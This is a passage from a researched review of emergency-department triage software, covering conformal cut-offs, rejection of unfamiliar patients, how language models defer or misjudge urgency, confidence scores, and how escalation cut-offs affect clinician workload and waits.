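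The improvement also shrank when You and colleagues looked at hospitals one by one. With logistic regression it fell from 1.9 points to about 0.5, with a neural network it almost vanished, and with XGBoost the new method did slightly worse than the standard one, though that difference could be due to chance. Pooled figures can make a method look better than it is because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one hospital has 95% coverage and another of the same size has 85%, the pooled figure meets a 90% target even though the second hospital falls short. A vendor with multi-site results should report them for each site.

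#### A change in how many patients are urgent

A tool can also lose coverage when the mix of patients changes, even if each kind of patient stays the same. If its sets cover 60% of urgent patients and 93.3% of the others, overall coverage is 90% in a department where 10% of patients are urgent, but 83% where 30% are. Separate cut-offs for each urgency level avoid this problem, since the coverage of each level doesn't depend on how common that level is.

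The audit by Li and colleagues shows what can happen when designers correct for the mix and then check only overall coverage. The researchers applied models trained on one group of lung cancer patients to another group of 123, of whom 28 died within two years. The system could release a patient without review, flag the patient as high-risk, or defer to a clinician. The researchers shifted all the predicted risks so that their average matched the death rate in a small local sample, then used other local patients to set a single conformal cut-off.

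| Method, clinical model | Patients sent for review | Patients who died, released without review |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, no correction | 100% | 0% |
| One cut-off, after correction | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate cut-offs | 95.6% | 1.7% |

After the correction, overall coverage hardly changed (from 91.7% to 91.0%) and the review workload fell by more than half, which are good results on the usual measures. However, the system released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Of the patients it released, 14.8% died within two years, compared with 22.8% of the whole group, so release was a weak sign of low risk.

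Separate cut-offs nearly eliminated these releases, but mostly by sending everyone for review. The calibration sample had 31 patients, of whom about 7 on average had died. In 77% of the random splits, it included 8 or fewer deaths, which was too few to release anyone. When Li and colleagues increased the sample to 61 patients, this shortage almost disappeared, but the system still sent 85% of patients for review.

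The percentages are rough because only 28 patients died. They also vary greatly between splits. In the worst 5% of splits, the corrected system released at least 77% of the patients who died. A second model, which used features of the scans, released about 41% of them with or without the correction, so the correction is only one way to reach this result. The measure is worth copying in tests of triage tools, where testers can count how many patients at level 1 or 2 got a recommendation of level 3, 4 or 5, and report that count beside the coverage.

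### Exclusion rules and input checks

Prediction sets do not protect patients who are unlike any in the training data. The sets depend on the model's own probabilities, so if a model trained only on adults gives one triage level a high probability for a baby, the set contains only that level and the tool shows it to the nurse. The tool therefore has to check whether the patient's record resembles the training data before the model runs.

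The simplest checks are written rules.

| Check | Example that fails |
|---|---|
| Intended use | A baby, when testers used only adult records |
| Competence boundary | A complaint on which the tool under-triaged too many patients |
| Required measurements | No blood pressure |
| Possible values | A temperature of 98.6 in a field for degrees Celsius |
| Consistency | A diastolic blood pressure higher than the systolic |

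Such rules are easy to audit and need no calibration data, but each depends on a field the tool can read. Age is nearly always available, while pregnancy may appear only in the nurse's free text or not at all. If the designers want to exclude pregnant patients, they may have to add a question to the triage form, and the tool should escalate the case if that question is unanswered.

In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) limited their sepsis model, COMPOSER, to adults. They excluded patients who had no heart rate or blood pressure on record by the time predictions began, patients who already had sepsis by then, and patients who stayed more than 21 days. A live tool can apply the age and measurement rules as they stand. But a patient's length of stay is unknown on arrival, and existing sepsis may not have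 been identified yet, so a buyer should check which of a study's exclusions the product can enforce.

Many models replace a missing value with an average. This is risky in triage, because the model then treats a blood pressure the nurse couldn't measure as normal. The reading may be missing because the patient was agitated, or because the pressure was too low for the machine to read.

An implausible value is similarly ambiguous. A heart rate of 25 may be a typing error for 125 or a sign of a dangerous heart block. The tool can't distinguish the two, and deleting the value would hide an emergency if the reading is correct. The tool should prompt the nurse to repeat the measurement immediately rather than queue the patient for later review.

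### How COMPOSER rejects unfamiliar patients

Written rules catch only the oddities that someone anticipated. COMPOSER, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour, adds a statistical check on the whole record. Before each estimate, it compares the record with examples from its training data, and if the record is too unusual, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk estimate.

The model uses 40 kinds of information, including vital signs, blood tests and age. It gives less weight to older measurements, then compresses the record into a shorter list of numbers. Shashikumar and colleagues built two reference collections of these lists, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. They chose examples by how complete the records were and how well the model performed on them.

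For a new record, COMPOSER calculates how dissimilar it is to the examples in a collection, using the angle between the lists of numbers. It calculates the same quantity, $\eta_i$, for each of the $M$ examples. The p-value is the share of examples at least as unusual as the new record:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \eta_i \ge \eta_{\text{new}}\}}{M}$$

If $p$ is above 0.05 for either collection, COMPOSER estimates the risk. Suppose each collection has 1,000 examples. If 30 examples in the sepsis collection are at least as unusual as a new record, the record's p-value there is 0.03, which is too low. If 120 examples in the other collection are at least as unusual, its p-value there is 0.12, so COMPOSER estimates the risk. A record with p-values of 0.03 and 0.02 is indeterminate.

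COMPOSER's check depends on how closely a patient's record resembles past records, while a prediction set depends on how the model divides its probability between triage levels. Both are useful in a triage tool because a familiar kind of patient can have two plausible levels, and the model can assign 94% probability to a single level for an unfamiliar one.

#### Results

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on the stored records of 515,720 patients from two US health systems. In the emergency departments, it rejected 13.6% to 16.1% of the hours for patients without sepsis and 6.5% to 9.9% of the hours shortly before sepsis. Because COMPOSER checks each patient repeatedly, a rejection at one hour was rarely final. In a typical group, it rejected all the relevant hours for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

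At the second health system's emergency departments, COMPOSER gave 0.038 false alarms per patient-hour, 78% fewer than the 0.172 from a plain neural network with the same inputs. Some of that reduction may come from the way COMPOSER weights old measurements, since the plain network lacked this feature as well as the rejection step. The share of alarms that were correct was almost the same for both models, at 13.4% and 13.0%. If this share and the false alarm rate were based on the same alarms, COMPOSER would also have given about 77% fewer correct alarms, which is impossible given its reported sensitivity. The two measures probably count alarms differently, so the 78% is only a rough guide.

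COMPOSER's emergency predictions start two hours after arrival, when blood tests may be back and the model has several readings to compare. A triage tool has only one set of vital signs and a line or two of text, so it has less information for recognizing an unusual patient. COMPOSER could also reject a patient and then warn about the same patient an hour later, whereas a triage tool assesses each patient only once. The University of California San Diego later used COMPOSER in its emergency departments, but as a sepsis alert after triage.

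Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating cases by the reason for rejection and the underlying risk score. For example, staff might order more tests when a record has too little data. For triage, the tool should at least store which check the patient failed, because staff can measure a missing blood pressure in a minute but need longer to assess an unfamiliar illness.

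Designers can test this kind of check by giving it records it should reject. They can run children's records through a tool for adults with the age rule switched off, or swap the complaints of two patients, and count how many the tool rejects. They should also count how many ordinary patients it rejects, especially at levels 1 and 2. Very sick patients are rare and have extreme vital signs, so the tool may reject them as unfamiliar even when their level is obvious.

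The tool applies its prediction sets only to patients who have passed the earlier checks, so the designers should calculate the conformal cut-off from calibration cases that also passed them. If a department later excludes another group, such as patients on dialysis, the remaining patients are a slightly different population. The designers should then remove that group from the calibration cases and recalculate the cut-off.

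## Language models that choose when to defer

The methods described so far calculate a confidence score for each patient and compare it with a cut-off. A designer can instead instruct a large language model to withhold a triage level until it has enough information. Recent tests suggest that this works badly. Models given the choice tend to assign a level early, and that level is often wrong.

### Triage from an unfinished conversation

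Most triage tests give the model a completed record, in which a nurse has already decided what to write down. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on the conversation that comes before the record. Two were commercial, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The other four were large and small versions of the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which anyone can download.

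Real triage conversations are private, so the researchers used language models to generate 425 conversations from emergency records in MIMIC-IV-ED, with roughly equal numbers at each ESI level. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The researchers stopped each conversation at five checkpoints and asked for an ESI level at each one. The first checkpoint came after four turns, once the patient had described the main complaint. The others came after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns, which cover the history and vital signs.

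They measured agreement with the reference level using quadratic weighted kappa. Like ordinary kappa, it compares agreement with chance, but it squares the size of each error, so an error of one level counts 1 and an error of three levels counts 9:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{average squared error expected by chance}}$$

If the tool's levels and the reference levels are both spread evenly across the five ESI levels, the average squared error expected by chance is 4. A tool with an average squared error of 1 would then score 0.75. A tool that assigns level 3 to every patient scores 0.

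| Model | Completed record | Opening complaint only | Whole conversation | Free to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 4, large | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Gemma 4, small | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3.5, large | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| Qwen 3.5, small | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.016 |

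The first three columns cover all 425 generated cases, and the last covers 50 of them. Every model did much worse on these conversations than on the completed records. The history and vital signs didn't help. No model improved noticeably between the first checkpoint and the last, and both Qwen models got significantly worse. The models put most patients at level 2 or 3, and every model under-triaged level 1 patients at every checkpoint.

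The drop in scores from completed records to conversations is less certain than the paper suggests. On the 50 conversations that clinicians wrote, three of the six models finished within 0.04 of their completed-record scores. This comparison is rough because the patients differ and the intervals are wide (0.37 to 0.83 for the larger Gemma). The reported average length of these conversations, 24.8 turns, also falls outside the stated range of 16 to 22. The finding that models did not improve as the conversation went on is firmer because it appeared in both sets.

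### When the models could wait

In a second test, each of the six models could commit to a level at each checkpoint or wait for the next one. By the halfway point, the models had committed on 68% to 89% of the generated conversations. Three clinicians did the same exercise on 50 of the conversations and tended to wait longer. Their agreement with the reference level was 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, though the paper's abstract gives 0.929 as the highest. The best model reached 0.295, and the two small models were barely better than chance.

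Committing too early is only part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had committed on 36% of conversations by the second checkpoint, compared with 53% for the larger Gemma model, but Claude's agreement was lower. Making a model wait longer may therefore help little if it uses the added information poorly.

The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high. All three co-wrote the paper, and they had two years, one year, and three months of emergency experience respectively. In Hong Kong, senior triage nurses with more than ten years' experience had an agreement score of 0.887 with each other on real notes. Generated conversations may be unusually easy for a person who reads them to the end. The gap between clinicians and models is too wide to be due to chance, but it could be a different size with real patients, who ramble, leave things out, and look ill or well.

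Waiting also differs from escalation because a model could never pass the patient to a clinician, and had to choose a level if it reached the end of the conversation. The test shows that these models are bad at determining when they have enough information. This suggests they may also be bad at determining when to escalate, but the test didn't measure that directly.

### What the models relied on

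To find out which part of the conversation determined the level, Srirag and colleagues edited the generated conversations and ran the models again.

| Edit | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Delete some of the later turns | Almost none |
| Delete the opening complaint | Down by 0.03 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint, and by 0.01 to 0.09 at the end |
| Move the opening complaint to the end | The same losses until the complaint appears, then close to normal |
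| Shuffle the turns | Down by 0.09 to 0.25 at the first checkpoint, almost none at the end |

The researchers conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, fixing on the first information they get and adjusting too little afterwards. I think the results show that the models rely heavily on the complaint but not much on its position. Once the models had the whole conversation, the order of the turns hardly mattered. Deleting the opening also did little harm by then, probably because later turns reveal the complaint. The models came fairly close when asked to infer the complaint from those turns alone.

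In the later turns of the generated conversations, Claude and GPT-5.5 also each identified an average of 3.8 red flags per level 1 patient and 1.8 per level 5 patient. The models seem to fail when they turn those facts into a triage level. The one-detail record test can check for this, for example by raising the heart rate from 80 to 130.

One possible fix is to have the language model collect the facts and a separate model assign the ESI level. Heerschap and colleagues tested something close to this, a version with added rules in which a statistical model assigned the level. It under-triaged more than twice as many patients as the language model did on its own. However, it coded any symptom missing from the notes as absent, so the idea may deserve a better test.

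Newer models have replaced Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 since the study and may do better, but extra reasoning alone is unlikely to be enough. Turning on Claude's reasoning mode lowered its agreement on whole generated conversations from 0.346 to 0.289.

### When deferral is the right answer

A model can defer only if the answer format allows it. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave 60 written cases to three small open-weight models. The models could answer that the patient should monitor symptoms at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. These answers are advice for patients at home, so the error rates are weak evidence about an emergency department tool, but the answer format can prevent deferral in both settings.

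Each model was tested in two formats. In one, it chose the letter of one of four answers. In the other, it replied freely, and two larger language models sorted each reply into one of those answers. Free text raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered that of Gemma 3 12B from 81.7% to 71.7%, so a designer can't assume that either format is safer.

The researchers then let the judges label a reply as deferred. Both judges found four deferrals in 60 replies from Gemma 3 12B, two from Qwen3-8B and none from Gemma 3 4B. One patient had symptoms of high blood pressure but gave no reading. The model advised emergency care for a reading above 180/120, a clinic visit that day or the next for 140 to 180, and a visit within two weeks for anything lower, then asked for the number. That is sensible advice, and in an emergency department a nurse could take the reading in a minute.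 But when the judges had only four answers to choose from, both recorded this reply as "see a doctor within weeks", according to the paper's appendix. The reference answer was one of the two most urgent, so this reasonable deferral counted as under-triage.

A clinician who was also a co-author reviewed 16 replies without seeing the judges' labels. The clinician considered three of the four Gemma deferrals appropriate, and marked six of the 16 cases as deferred. Two cases caused disagreement about deferral:

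- In one, the model advised monitoring at home, which matched the reference. The clinician thought it should have deferred, because only time would show whether the symptoms would subside.
- In the other, the reference answer was emergency care. The judges read the reply as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The clinician read it as a deferral, and a wrong one, because the patient needed an urgent recommendation.

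The clinician seems to have labelled the right course of action in the first case and the model's actual reply in the second, so the instructions may have been unclear. One clinician's labels on 16 hand-picked cases are too few to estimate how often deferral is appropriate, but they do show that a correct triage level doesn't prove the model was right to assign one rather than defer. To test deferral properly, designers need several clinicians to mark which records contain too little information before any of them sees the tool's output.

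### Why diagnostic skill is not enough

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared the diagnoses of OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians, using the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. Each listed possible diagnoses from the information available at triage, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source. The model's list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. Newer models have since replaced o1 and may do better.

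Judging urgency is different from making a diagnosis. Two patients can both have asthma, but one needs help breathing now and the other needs a new inhaler. ChatGPT Health often under-triaged worsening asthma even though the illness was obvious. A nurse can also get the triage level right without knowing the diagnosis. Chest pain that could be a heart attack is level 2 even if it turns out to be acid reflux, so the nurse needs to think of the dangerous explanation rather than identify the true one. On 18 teaching cases, an early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss at triage, which was not significantly better than the physicians' results.

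The simulations by Heerschap and colleagues included 12 cases of stroke, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and heart attack, each run 20 times. The language model on its own named the condition as its main diagnosis in 165 of 240 runs, and the ESI level it chose most often for each case was right in 6 of the 12 cases. The version with added rules named the condition in only 108 runs but got the level right in 8 cases. The version that diagnosed more accurately was therefore not more accurate at assigning urgency, though 12 cases are too few to show which version does that better.

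o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 cases. A tool could identify those cases for deferral only if the model's confidence was lower in them than in the rest, and the 67.1% accuracy score doesn't show whether it was.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next, rather than on diagnostic accuracy. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey criticised the press release for presenting a test of second opinions as a test of emergency room decisions.

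### Getting a usable confidence score

A designer can still use a language model for triage without letting it decide when to defer, if the tool can get a confidence score for each recommendation. There are four main ways to get this score.

#### Stated confidence

The easiest way to decide when a language model should defer is to prompt the model to rate its confidence. Wong's *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* describes a Hong Kong system that does this. For each patient, the language model DeepSeek-V3 retrieves relevant triage guidelines and similar past cases, then outputs a triage level with an explanation and a confidence label of high, medium or low. On 236 completed triage notes, its agreement with an expert panel, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.902, compared with 0.801 without retrieval.

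Those figures show that the triage levels are good, but not that the confidence label identifies the wrong ones. The model generates the label as text, just as it generates the level, and could attach "high" to nearly every patient. A buyer should ask for the under-triage rate at each label. Three labels also give a department very little control over how many cases the software answers. If 70% of patients get "high", 25% "medium" and 5% "low", the department can have it answer only 70%, 95% or 100% of cases.

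The same system offers a finer signal in the spread of its provisional triage levels. The model assigns one level from its own assessment of risk, another from the guidelines and a third from past cases, then reconciles them. A patient with provisional levels of 2, 3 and 4 looks like a better candidate for escalation than one with three 3s, regardless of the label.

#### Repeated sampling

The tool can also run the same record several times and count how often it gives the same level. If seven runs out of ten give level 3, the score is 0.7. This requires some randomness in the output. Wong set the randomness to zero, and the results hardly varied over five runs. That system also needs about a minute per patient, so ten runs one after another would take about ten minutes.

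A more consistent system can be less accurate. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases 20 times each. Their version with added rules gave each case the same ESI level every time, while the language model alone gave its most common level in 85% of runs on average. However, the version with added rules was less accurate in their 10,030-case test. It used a fixed statistical formula to set the level, so repeating the run could not reveal any uncertainty.

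Srirag and colleagues took the majority triage level from five samples. On whole generated conversations, this lowered agreement for all six models, though only slightly for GPT-5.5. This is evidence against using voting to improve the triage level. It doesn't show whether disagreement between samples predicts errors, as it would need to for use as a confidence score. But a model that relies too heavily on the complaint may well give the same wrong level all five times.

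#### Token probabilities

A language model generates text in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the prompt asks for a single digit, the tool can read the probabilities of "1" to "5" and use them like any classifier's probabilities. This needs only one run of the model, but the model's supplier has to make the probabilities available.

A model's raw probabilities can be misleading. Srirag and colleagues measured the surprisal of the reference level, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that level. A model that gave each of the five levels 20% would score 1.61. At the first checkpoint of the generated conversations, the four open-weight models averaged between 2.22 and 8.45. By this measure, all four did worse than an even guess because they were so sure of their wrong answers.

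Surprisal then rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 as evidence came in over the rest of the conversation, so the probability of the reference level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its earlier value. On the clinician-written conversations, surprisal rose for three of the models and fell for one.

Recalibration on past patients can correct a model's general overconfidence, and designers can then use the corrected probabilities in the expected-cost rule. Recalibration can't help if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, so designers should first draw a risk–coverage curve to check for this. They also need to recalibrate whenever they change the prompt, because even a small change can affect accuracy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that shuffling which letter stood for which answer raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 55.0% to 69.8%.

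#### A separate checker

The last option is to have something else check the recommendation. If that is a second language model, it may make the same mistakes as the first. On the generated conversations, the six models had an average weighted kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with each other, depending on the checkpoint, but none scored above 0.50 with the reference level. A checker that agrees with a wrong level would make the tool look more reliable than it is.

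Heerschap and colleagues compared model judges with clinicians as part of SAFE-Triage, their evaluation framework. GPT-5.2 and two critical care doctors scored the output of both triage tools on 40 cases, for qualities such as diagnostic accuracy and whether the recommendation was appropriate. The average correlation between the model's scores and the doctors' was about 0.19, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. Even this overstates the agreement, because the average ignored minus signs and so counted opposite rankings as agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another company, did about as well. The doctors gave one tool nearly full marks throughout, which left little variation to match and probably lowered the correlation.

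For the version with added rules, GPT-5.2's correlation with the doctors on whether the recommendation was appropriate rose from 0.31 to 0.73 when the researchers also gave it reference answers prepared by clinicians. Using a model judge this way could save time in testing, where clinicians can write the answers in advance, but a checker at the triage desk has no such answer for a new patient. Both model judges preferred the same tool as the doctors overall, so they may be useful for comparing two versions of a tool even though they are poor at identifying individual bad recommendations.

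A checker can also read the model's internal state instead of its text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of their three models. While a model was processing the case description, the classifiers predicted whether the reference answer included emergency care with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00. When the model chose its answer, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.88 for the Gemma models and no better than chance for Qwen. A checker could therefore escalate a patient when the internal signal indicates an emergency but the recommendation doesn't. The study had only 60 cases, and the researchers warn that such signals are not yet a validated clinical monitor. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

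For now, a conventional model that uses vital signs and other structured data is probably the more promising checker. It doesn't use the conversation, so it can't misread it, and its errors are less likely to coincide with the language model's. Designers can test this by measuring how many of the language model's under-triaged patients the checker catches and how many correctly triaged patients it escalates.

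## Deciding how many patients to escalate

Whether the tool uses a confidence score or an error limit, its designers must set a cut-off that determines how many patients it escalates. The best cut-off depends on how much harm the tool's errors cause in the cases it handles itself, how accurate clinicians are on the cases it escalates, and how much staff time the escalations take. Designers can estimate the tool's errors from stored records. Clinicians' accuracy and spare time differ between departments, so two hospitals with the same tool may need different cut-offs.

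### Errors per 1,000 patients

At its published rates, CRS-Triage, the model with a confidence score built for triage, would under-triage 96 of 1,000 patients like those in MIMIC-IV-ED if it recommended a level for all of them. At an 80% answer rate, it would under-triage 4.7% of the 800 patients it answers for, or about 38, and clinicians would triage the other 200. The model would have under-triaged about 58 of those 200, or 29%, so handing them to clinicians reduces total under-triage only if clinicians under-triage fewer than about 29% of them.

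The same calculation works for any tool. If $u_1$ is the tool's under-triage rate when it answers everyone and $u_a$ is its rate among answered cases at answer rate $a$, the break-even rate for clinicians is

$$\frac{u_1 - a\,u_a}{1-a} = \frac{0.096 - 0.8 \times 0.047}{0.2} \approx 0.29$$

| Clinicians' under-triage rate on the 200 | Under-triaged by clinicians | Under-triaged by the tool | Total |
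|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| 15% | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 23% | 46 | 38 | 84 |
| 29% | 58 | 38 | 96 |
| 40% | 80 | 38 | 118 |

The 5% and 23% error rates come from *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, which cites a Korean study where nurses under-triaged about 5% of patients and a review of other studies that put the figure at about 23%. Those rates cover all patients, but the tool escalates the ones it has trouble triaging. If nurses also have trouble with those patients, their error rate on the 200 escalated patients will be higher.

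A department can't get the clinicians' rate from the CRS-Triage study, because triage nurses assigned the study's reference levels. The department has to measure the rate separately, by having clinicians triage escalated patients without a recommendation and having blinded experts assign the reference levels. It should also recalculate the 29% against the experts' levels.

The sample needn't be huge. If clinicians under-triage 15% of 100 escalated patients, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the top of the range is about 22%, well below 29%. If they under-triage 23%, it takes about 190 patients to distinguish that rate from 29%. The clinicians should see the same escalation message that the live tool will show, since *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding a prediction can itself change what clinicians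 decide.

Over-triage has its own break-even rate. Qiang and colleagues' results for their second dataset, MC-MED, imply that escalation reduces both kinds of error only if clinicians under-triage fewer than 35% of the escalated patients and over-triage fewer than 34%. The tool would have given the wrong level to about 69% of these patients, so escalation is clearly picking out hard cases. Clinicians could still do better than the tool on one kind of error and worse on the other.

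### Turning rates into workload

Abdulai and colleagues, whose model predicts where patients go after the emergency department, reported "Don't know" rates of 4.9% and 34.5% at two confidence settings. In a department with 200 arrivals a day, those rates would mean about 10 and 69 escalations. Assuming each escalation takes five minutes, clinicians would spend about 50 minutes a day on them at the lower rate and 5.8 hours at the higher one. An 80% answer rate would mean 40 escalations, taking 3.3 hours.

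Whether escalation adds work depends on who assesses the patient. A nurse who would triage every patient anyway does roughly the same work as before the department bought the software, so the department loses only the time a recommendation would have saved. A second assessment by a senior nurse or doctor is new work and takes that person away from other patients.

Some evidence suggests that a second opinion needn't delay patients. *Workflow Bottlenecks and Staff Readiness in an NHS Emergency Urology Clinic* found that escalation to senior clinicians did not significantly lengthen a patient's visit, while ordering investigations added more than an hour. But that was a walk-in clinic for one specialty, and visit length doesn't show what the senior clinician would otherwise have been doing. Researchers have also built queueing models of triage staffing, including one by Kamali and colleagues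 on when a physician should lead triage instead of a nurse. *Evaluation of a Split Flow Model for the Emergency Department* (2022) notes that such models would be better if their objectives accounted for what happens to patients.

A designer can weigh errors against staff time by calculating how many minutes it takes to avoid one error. The CRS-Triage results imply an average penalty of about 1.44 per patient in the first tenth escalated and 0.96 in the next, on a scale where under-triage by one level has a penalty of 3. Suppose clinicians' errors carry an average penalty of 0.55 per patient in both tenths, as in the earlier expected-cost example. For 1,000 patients, escalating each tenth takes 500 minutes of staff time at five minutes per patient.

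| | First tenth | Second tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty avoided per patient | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Equivalent cases of under-triage avoided | 30 | 14 |
| Staff minutes per case avoided | 17 | 36 |

Escalating the second tenth of patients takes about twice as much staff time for each error avoided as escalating the first. A department might decide that avoiding an error is worth 36 minutes of a senior doctor's time, or that the doctor would do more good in the resuscitation room.

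### When the department is crowded

Clinicians can receive far more escalations in a busy hour than the daily average implies. An average of 69 escalations a day is about three an hour. If patients arrive at random during a busy evening at an average of 16 an hour, the same 34.5% rate produces an average of five or six escalations an hour. About one such hour in ten brings nine or more, which would take one clinician at least 45 minutes to assess.

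Waiting times rise steeply as a clinician gets busier. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals, one clinician and tasks that vary in length around an average of $s$ minutes, the average wait before a task starts is

$$W = s \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time the clinician is busy. With five-minute tasks, a clinician who is busy 80% of the time keeps patients waiting 20 minutes on average. At 90% the wait is 45 minutes. The difference between the two is only 1.2 extra tasks an hour, so a slightly stricter cut-off can more than double the wait if the senior doctor was already stretched.

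The wait for a clinician can cancel the benefit of escalation. Sax and colleagues found that under-triage delayed the CT order for patients with a torn aorta by about nine minutes. If the tool escalates such a patient and no clinician reviews the case for 20 minutes, the patient may be worse off than if the tool had assigned the wrong triage level. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* cites studies linking crowding to delays in clot-dissolving drugs, antibiotics, asthma treatment and pain relief, and notes that such delays put under-triaged patients at particular risk.

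Crowding seems to affect the wait for triage more than its accuracy. *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* found no association between the number of visits per hour and how often Korean nurses chose the right triage level. It also cites earlier work in which patients waited longer for triage as the department filled up. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a department could use one estimate of clinicians' accuracy for both quiet and busy shifts, but it has to measure waits when it is busiest.

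A department can also simulate a cut-off before using it. The simulation in *Triage effectiveness* keeps the real times at which physicians saw patients and changes only the order, so that the most urgent patient waiting is always seen next. A designer could replay a few months of arrivals in the same way, mark the patients the tool would have escalated, and assign them to the times when a senior clinician was free. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives a more mathematical model of software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list. It calculates average waits for one or several radiologists at different levels of software accuracy, arrival rate and reading speed.

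### Should the cut-off change with the queue?

Several research groups have concluded that the cut-off for escalating a case should depend on how busy the reviewers are. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied systems that send doubtful social-media posts to human reviewers. A fixed cut-off sends too many posts when traffic is heavy, and when traffic is light it leaves reviewers idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught. Their method sends a post for review only if the expected loss from relying on the software exceeds the estimated loss from lengthening the queue.

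Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derived the best rule for a language model backed by a queue of experts. If $h$ is the chance that the model is right, $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $M(b)$ is the cost of adding one case to a queue of $b$, the system should defer when

$$c_e(1-h) > M(b)$$

$M$ also depends on how much of the shift remains. Suppose the penalty for a wrong triage level is 10, and the penalty for adding a patient to the queue is 1 when nobody is waiting and 4 when five patients are. The tool then escalates patients whose chance of getting a wrong level is above 10% when the queue is empty, and above 40% when five patients are waiting. When the queue is full, the tool has to triage every patient itself.

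This rule is right for the problem as posed, but it is dangerous in triage. A patient with a 30% chance of being assigned the wrong triage level is seen by a clinician on a quiet morning, but gets only the software's doubtful recommendation on a crowded evening, when staff have the least time to question it.

Saketos and colleagues also assume that a case gets either the software's answer or an expert's, and that experts are always right. But if no senior clinician is free, an emergency department can instead withhold the tool's level and let the triage nurse decide unaided. The department can then keep the cut-off for showing a level fixed and vary how many of the escalated patients get a second assessment. The nurse may do worse than the senior clinician, but the department can measure the difference, and the nurse at least doesn't see a low-confidence level from the tool.

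### Fixed cut-offs, daily budgets and ranked queues

A fixed cut-off handles two patients with the same record the same way at any hour, and auditors can easily check the rule. The workload varies, however. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated a sepsis alert using data from eight New York hospitals. In the simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients and can check only some of them during a shift. The assistant checks 60% of flagged patients and 10% of the others. Common fixed cut-offs lost up to 40% of the sepsis cases that the assistant could have reached with the best cut-off for each level of capacity.

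Their simpler example with 100 people shows why. Flagging the 40 with the highest scores leads to 30 requests for care, 24 from flagged people and 6 from the rest. If staff can handle 40 requests, ten places go unused, and flagging 60 people would be better. If staff can handle only 10 and choose among the requests at random, less serious cases take places from more serious ones, and flagging 30 would be better. Flagging only 10 would be worse than flagging 30, because 9 of the 15 requests would then come from people who weren't flagged. Patients compete for a senior doctor's time in an emergency department in the same way, since nurses also ask about patients whom the tool didn't escalate.

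The 40% is not a forecast for triage, because one clinician supplied the estimates of how often staff check patients, and because a sepsis alert picks out patients who are probably ill, while escalation picks out those whose triage level is uncertain. The simulation still gives buyers a reason to compare tools at the number of patients their staff can check. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, a model with an AUC of 0.806 found up to 22.8% more sepsis cases than one with an AUC of 0.826.

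A daily budget caps the workload instead, but on the busiest days it runs out before the late arrivals are seen. Suppose a department allows 40 escalations a day, enough for 200 arrivals at a 20% escalation rate. On a day with 260 arrivals, the budget runs out after about 200 of them. The tool would have escalated about 12 of the last 60 patients, and at the CRS-Triage rates it under-triages three or four of those 12.

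Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, handle workload limits better by choosing the best assignment for a whole batch of cases at once. In a bank fraud test with nine simulated analysts, this cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. They also note that balancing workload over a month is different from balancing it daily. In an emergency department, even a day is too long. Triage also cannot wait for a batch, because the tool must decide about a patient at noon without knowing who will arrive at six. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most deferral methods with workload limits still learn their rules from stored data rather than adapting during use.

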